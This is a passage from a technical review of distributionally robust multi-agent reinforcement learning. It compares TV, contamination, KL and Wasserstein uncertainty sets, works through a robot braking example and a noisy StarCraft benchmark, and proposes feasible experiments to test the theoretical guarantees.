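Ghosh and colleagues name the most obvious obstacle, the size of the tables. The StarCraft map in Qu and colleagues' test has eight units. If each unit's two coordinates and health could take only 20 values each, the map would have 20²⁴ states, or about 10³¹.

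The number of samples required may be a second obstacle that deters experiments, since Wang's guarantee for eight agents takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ transitions. This inference is weak, because a researcher can run the same algorithm with a millionth of the data and measure the resulting gap.

Researchers acknowledge that equilibrium solvers are a problem. McMahan and colleagues point out that the offline method of Blanchet and colleagues relies on an efficient planning routine that did not exist. Ghosh and colleagues ran their experiment with independent learners, which avoided the solver, so they tested a different algorithm from the one in their theorem.

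In their four-agent game, though, the solver was practical to run. Without the irrelevant contexts, each agent has only a safe and a risky policy, so there are 16 joint policies. The full algorithm could have listed them all and found a coarse correlated equilibrium with a linear programme in 16 variables.

### General-sum theory and cooperative benchmarks

Qu and colleagues observe that earlier work on uncertain dynamics often assumes that agents see the full state or receive individual rewards. Their own benchmarks have neither feature. Ghosh and colleagues leave partially observed games to future work. This mismatch probably keeps the theorems from being applied to the benchmarks, though this is an inference.

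Treating an agent's whole history as its state would make the table far larger. An agent with ten possible observations and five actions has 10¹⁰ × 5⁹ possible histories by its tenth observation, or about 2 × 10¹⁶, and a day in the building simulator has 288 steps.

When agents share a reward, they can have an equilibrium gap of zero and still coordinate on a poor outcome, so users of cooperative benchmarks have good reason to prefer the return to the gap as a measure. The gap is more informative in games with conflicting interests, such as car racing.

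### What it takes to measure the gap

A researcher can estimate an ordinary return by averaging enough episodes. The gap is the difference between two worst-case values, which can't be measured directly from any number of training episodes because they belong to models the agents never played in. Finding the best deviation also requires searching over policies and computing a new worst case for each one.

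This probably explains why benchmark studies report returns, but not why studies of small constructed games also do. When the researcher knows the nominal model, the two robust recursions from the section on uncertainty sets give the exact gap. With 100 states, ten steps and two agents with five actions each, the recursions take about 100,000 robust backups, which a laptop can do in seconds. With eight agents they take about 6 billion, which is still possible on a larger machine.

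### A deterministic robot and a slippery floor

Even with unlimited computing power, a theorem's guarantee applies only if the deployed environment lies in the uncertainty set. For many simulators of physical systems, the usual sets leave out the errors that developers worry about most.

Suppose a warehouse robot travelling at 2 m/s locks its wheels. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.5, it slides v²/(2μg) = 40.8 cm. If the real floor has a coefficient of 0.495, it slides 41.2 cm. The simulator is deterministic and records positions to the millimetre, so it puts probability 1 on a stop at 408 mm, while the real floor puts probability 1 on a stop at 412 mm. The two distributions don't overlap, and their TV distance is

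½(1 + 1) = 1.

A 1% error in friction therefore produces the largest possible total variation (TV) distance, 1, wherever the robot brakes hard enough for the error to affect its motion. A TV ball contains the real floor's dynamics only if its radius is 1, and with that radius the agents ignore the future altogether. A contamination set would need θ = 1, and the KL and chi-square distances between the simulated and real dynamics are infinite.

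A coarser table makes the distance look smaller, and so makes the TV radius look more reassuring. If the cells are 10 cm wide and the robot's exact position within its cell is random, the error changes the next cell in about 4% of cases. With 1 cm cells, it does so in up to 41% of cases.

Randomness in the simulator has a similar but better justified effect, because it makes the two distributions overlap. If the stopping point already varies with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the overlap is heavy and the total variation (TV) distance is only 0.08. TV uncertainty sets can therefore suit noisy systems or faults that occur with some probability, but they are a poor fit for precise simulators whose constants are slightly wrong.

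The older theory of stochastic games has a related limit. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) describes a 2003 theorem by Eilon Solan for games between two players with opposed interests. As a game's transition probabilities approach those of a given game, its long-run value approaches that game's value, provided no previously impossible transition becomes possible. The friction error breaks that condition. Even when the condition holds, it is not known whether some approximately optimal strategies work across all the nearby games.

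### What Wasserstein sets add

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move as well as how much of it moves. Its simplest version, W₁, is the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure the two floors are 4 mm apart, so a ball with a radius of 5 mm contains the real floor. The 2019 paper *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* already placed such a ball around a simulator's dynamics for a single agent.

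The backup again has a dual form:

B_σ(p, u) = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ Σ p(s′) min over y of {u(y) + λd(s′, y)} − λσ ].

Here d is the distance between states and λ is a penalty on moving probability. If the value of a state changes by at most L per millimetre, a radius of 5 mm lowers the backup by at most 5L. If another robot is 41 cm ahead, the value drops sharply there, and the worst case correctly includes the collision.

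The set still contains some strange models, because W₁ limits only the average distance. With a radius of 5 mm, 1% of the probability can still move by 50 cm. W₂, which uses the root mean square distance, reduces this to 0.01%. The designer also has to choose d sensibly, since two points on either side of a wall are close in a straight line but far apart for a robot. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a poor choice of distance as a main cause of failure in imitation learning and describes an imitation learning method that can use a learned distance based on reachability.

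Existing TV results don't carry over usefully. Let d_min be the smallest distance between two states and d_max the largest. The W₁ ball of radius σ then contains the contamination set with θ = σ/d_max, and lies inside the TV ball of radius σ/d_min:

- With positions in millimetres and σ = 5 mm, the outer TV radius would be 5, which is no restriction at all.
- In a warehouse 50 m across, the inner set has θ = 0.0001. It guarantees an effective horizon of at most 10,000 steps, so it gives no saving in samples for tasks shorter than that.

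*Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the outer TV ball to extend a single-agent result to Wasserstein sets. The extension requires a radius below half of d_min, a limit of 0.5 mm here, which excludes the friction error. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) states more generally that problems with different uncertainty sets are fundamentally different and that results for one may not solve another.

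More methods exist for the single-agent case. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) lists earlier work on robust Q-learning and fast Bellman updates for Wasserstein ambiguity sets, though it notes that the worst-case model usually has no closed form.

With several agents, it is easier to prove that an equilibrium exists than that the agents can learn one. McMahan and colleagues' existence theorem covers closed, convex s-rectangular sets of transition models, including those formed by Wasserstein balls around each row. Learning results also exist, but for one-shot games. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Pantazis and colleagues (2025) let each agent choose its own aversion to distribution shifts. They replace the hard limit on the radius with a penalty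 and prove that their algorithm's average regret falls to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes strong monotonicity, a demanding condition on how the agents' incentives change with their decisions.

*Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does treat games with many steps. The agents are interchangeable, and each responds to the distribution of the whole population over a finite set of states. The paper proves that equilibria exist for any finite number of agents, and that a suitably continuous equilibrium of the infinite-population game is an approximate equilibrium of the finite game when there are enough agents. The framework allows Wasserstein balls, but it treats any two different states as equally far apart. The Wasserstein distance W₁ then equals the total variation distance, so an error of 4 mm counts as much as one of 40 m.

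None of these results bounds the number of transitions needed to learn a Wasserstein-robust equilibrium of a Markov game. DR-NVI's general approach would still make sense with the backup above in place of the TV one, but the sample bound would need a new proof.

### The StarCraft test lies outside the guarantee

The same reasoning applies to the observation noise in Qu and colleagues' StarCraft test. Their uncertainty set covers transitions between joint histories, so noise can count as a change in the dynamics. The guarantee then holds if the noisy game belongs to the set.

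A contamination set requires the next history to follow the training distribution with probability at least 1 − θ. In training, each observation is a fixed function of the state. Continuous Gaussian noise reproduces that exact observation with probability zero, so the noisy game belongs to the set only at θ = 1. Rounding the observations would make little difference. If the agents saw positions to the nearest tenth, noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 would leave a coordinate unchanged about 5% of the time. Three agents that each see five enemies observe 30 coordinates, and the probability that all of them stay the same is about 10⁻³⁸.

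The noise also violates the model's assumption that the agents' joint observations reveal the full state, so the stated guarantee does not cover this test. A small θ helped and a large one hurt. None of the sets with θ below 1 contains the noisy game, so the improvement is an empirical finding about noise and does not confirm the theorem, although Qu and colleagues write that this pattern fits their theory.

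A Wasserstein set would help less here than on the slippery floor. The noise moves an enemy's apparent position by 0.94 on average, on a scale from about −1 to 1, and a ball that large would allow the enemy to be almost anywhere in view. This error is large both physically and in TV distance, while the friction error was large only in TV distance.

A small change to the test would bring it much closer to the theory. If each agent's command failed independently with probability 0.05, all three would go through with probability 0.95³ = 0.857. The changed transitions would then lie in a contamination set with θ = 0.143, whatever happened after a failure. The designer would also have to base rewards on the resulting state, because otherwise a failed attack would change the reward for the chosen action. The theorem's other assumptions would still need checking.

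### Estimating a radius from deployment data

Qu and colleagues say that the radius should in theory come from a prior estimate of how wrong the model is. The direct way to estimate this is to compare next-state frequencies in the simulator with those in deployment logs, but sampling error inflates the result. Suppose ten next states are equally likely in both environments, and the developer has 100 observations from each. The estimated TV distance averages about 0.17, although the true distance is zero. A rectangular set with one radius needs the largest distance over all rows, so the noisiest row could determine the radius. KL estimates fail if the logs contain a next state that the simulator never produces.

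Developers usually do better to estimate the physical quantities and use the simulator to convert them into distances. If braking records show that the friction coefficient is between 0.49 and 0.50, the developer can run the simulator with both values and measure how far the stopping point moves. It moves by 2 mm at 1 m/s and by 19 mm at 3 m/s. A single radius for the agent has to cover the fastest case, which adds to the pessimism that rectangular sets already cause.

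Data from several sites can show how often a radius is large enough. Suppose a company measures the distance between its simulator and the real dynamics at 19 warehouses and uses the largest distance as the radius. If the next warehouse is of the same kind, its distance will fall within that radius with probability of at least 95%. The calculation assumes accurate measurements and does not apply to an unusual new site.

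Grand-Clément describes a way to use several estimated models directly. The designer puts a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of the estimates, which is equivalent to solving an ordinary robust problem with an s-rectangular set. This equivalence assumes that the transition probabilities are redrawn at every step. When a norm measures the distance between models, the set then lies in a ball around the average of the estimates. If half the warehouses have slippery floors and half do not, the method protects against a floor that keeps changing between the two, but may not protect against one that stays slippery all day.

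Agents may also have different data. *Nash equilibrium seeking for a class of quadratic-bilinear Wasserstein distributionally robust games* (2024) lets each agent build a Wasserstein ball around its own samples and set its own radius. These balls match the separate uncertainty sets of a robust Markov game, although the paper covers only one-shot games.

Qu and colleagues chose the radius that gave good results in Tampa and Honolulu. This is a reasonable way to get a good policy, but the radius may be too small for the uncertainty set to contain those cities' dynamics, so the guarantee may not apply even when the agents do well. The test also no longer shows that worst-case training copes with unseen shifts, because the developers used examples of those shifts to tune it. A fair comparison would let the baseline use the same examples.

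Picking the highest score also tends to overstate performance. If five radii are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.06 too high on average.

### Whether a theorem needs an experiment

A theorist can fairly reply that none of this is a defect in the theorems. If the proof is correct, DR-NVI finds an approximate equilibrium in every game that meets the assumptions, so simulating one of those games would not strengthen the guarantee. A worst-case bound also need not predict typical performance, because it has to hold for the hardest game. An algorithm could need only a thousandth of the prescribed data on an easy game without contradicting the bound.

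This defence works for the mathematical claims. However, most of the papers motivate their theorems with the sim-to-real gap, and proofs alone cannot show whether the theorems help with that gap. Experiments can test whether a real deployment meets the assumptions, whether its dynamics fall inside the chosen uncertainty set, and whether a neural network comes close to the exact robust values that the theorems describe.

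Small calculations can catch mistakes in the theory as well. A short program could have found the equilibrium in Roch and Wang's three-state example.

### A feasible sequence of tests

The two-agent running example is large enough for a useful test. A researcher could run DR-NVI on it with 20, 80, 320 and 1,280 samples per row and compute the exact gap each time. If the error scales as the bound suggests, each fourfold increase in samples should halve the gap. Repeating this with three and four agents, and then with Wang's algorithm at the same total sample budgets, would show where Wang's algorithm starts to need less data in practice. The formulas put that point at eight agents, but they leave out the constants. The tests should include both random games and the hard games from the lower-bound proof.

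The same games can test neural methods. In a fully observed cooperative version, a researcher could compare the values learned by Qu and colleagues' robust networks with the exact robust values. The researcher would choose the test dynamics from inside the uncertainty set, so if the networks did badly, it could not be because the test dynamics fell outside the set.

When a game's table is too large to fit in memory, the researcher can approximate the best deviation by freezing all agents but one and training that agent to exploit the others under worst-case dynamics. The gap is the deviation's worst-case return minus the original policy's, and a search for the worst model may miss it in either case. The gap looks too large if the search misses the worst model for the deviation, and too small if it misses the one for the original policy.

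The dual form helps with the first problem. If the averages are accurate, any cap α gives a backup no higher than the true one, so a poor choice understates the value of deviating. The original policy's return under any model in the set is at least as high as its worst-case return, so subtracting that return from the understated deviation value gives a lower bound on the gap. A low bound doesn't prove that the agents are near an equilibrium, since a better deviation may exist. Running the procedure first on the small games would show how much of the true gap it usually finds.

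A benchmark with measured shifts could use the StarCraft test with failing commands or a multi-robot simulator with wrong masses or friction. For each test environment, the researcher should report its distance from the training environment and whether it lies in the uncertainty set. Each setting needs many episodes, so that the worst result is the lowest average return. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses the lowest single run instead.

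Researchers could test the guarantee itself with almost no extra work by comparing the agents' average return with the robust value that the network predicts for the final policy at the start of an episode. For any dynamics inside the uncertainty set, the average return should be at least as high as the predicted value. If it is lower, the predicted value is not a guaranteed minimum.

The baselines need as much tuning as the robust method, since hyperparameters can matter more than the choice of algorithm. One baseline should be ordinary training with a lower discount factor, because that is the only change contamination training makes. Another should be ordinary training on a mixture of the environments used for tuning.

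The researcher would also need more than five random seeds. In Qu and colleagues' New York test with QMIX, the TV version led by 0.042. If that is the true difference and results vary across seeds as much as they did there, the researcher would need about 57 seeds per method for the difference to reach twice its standard error.
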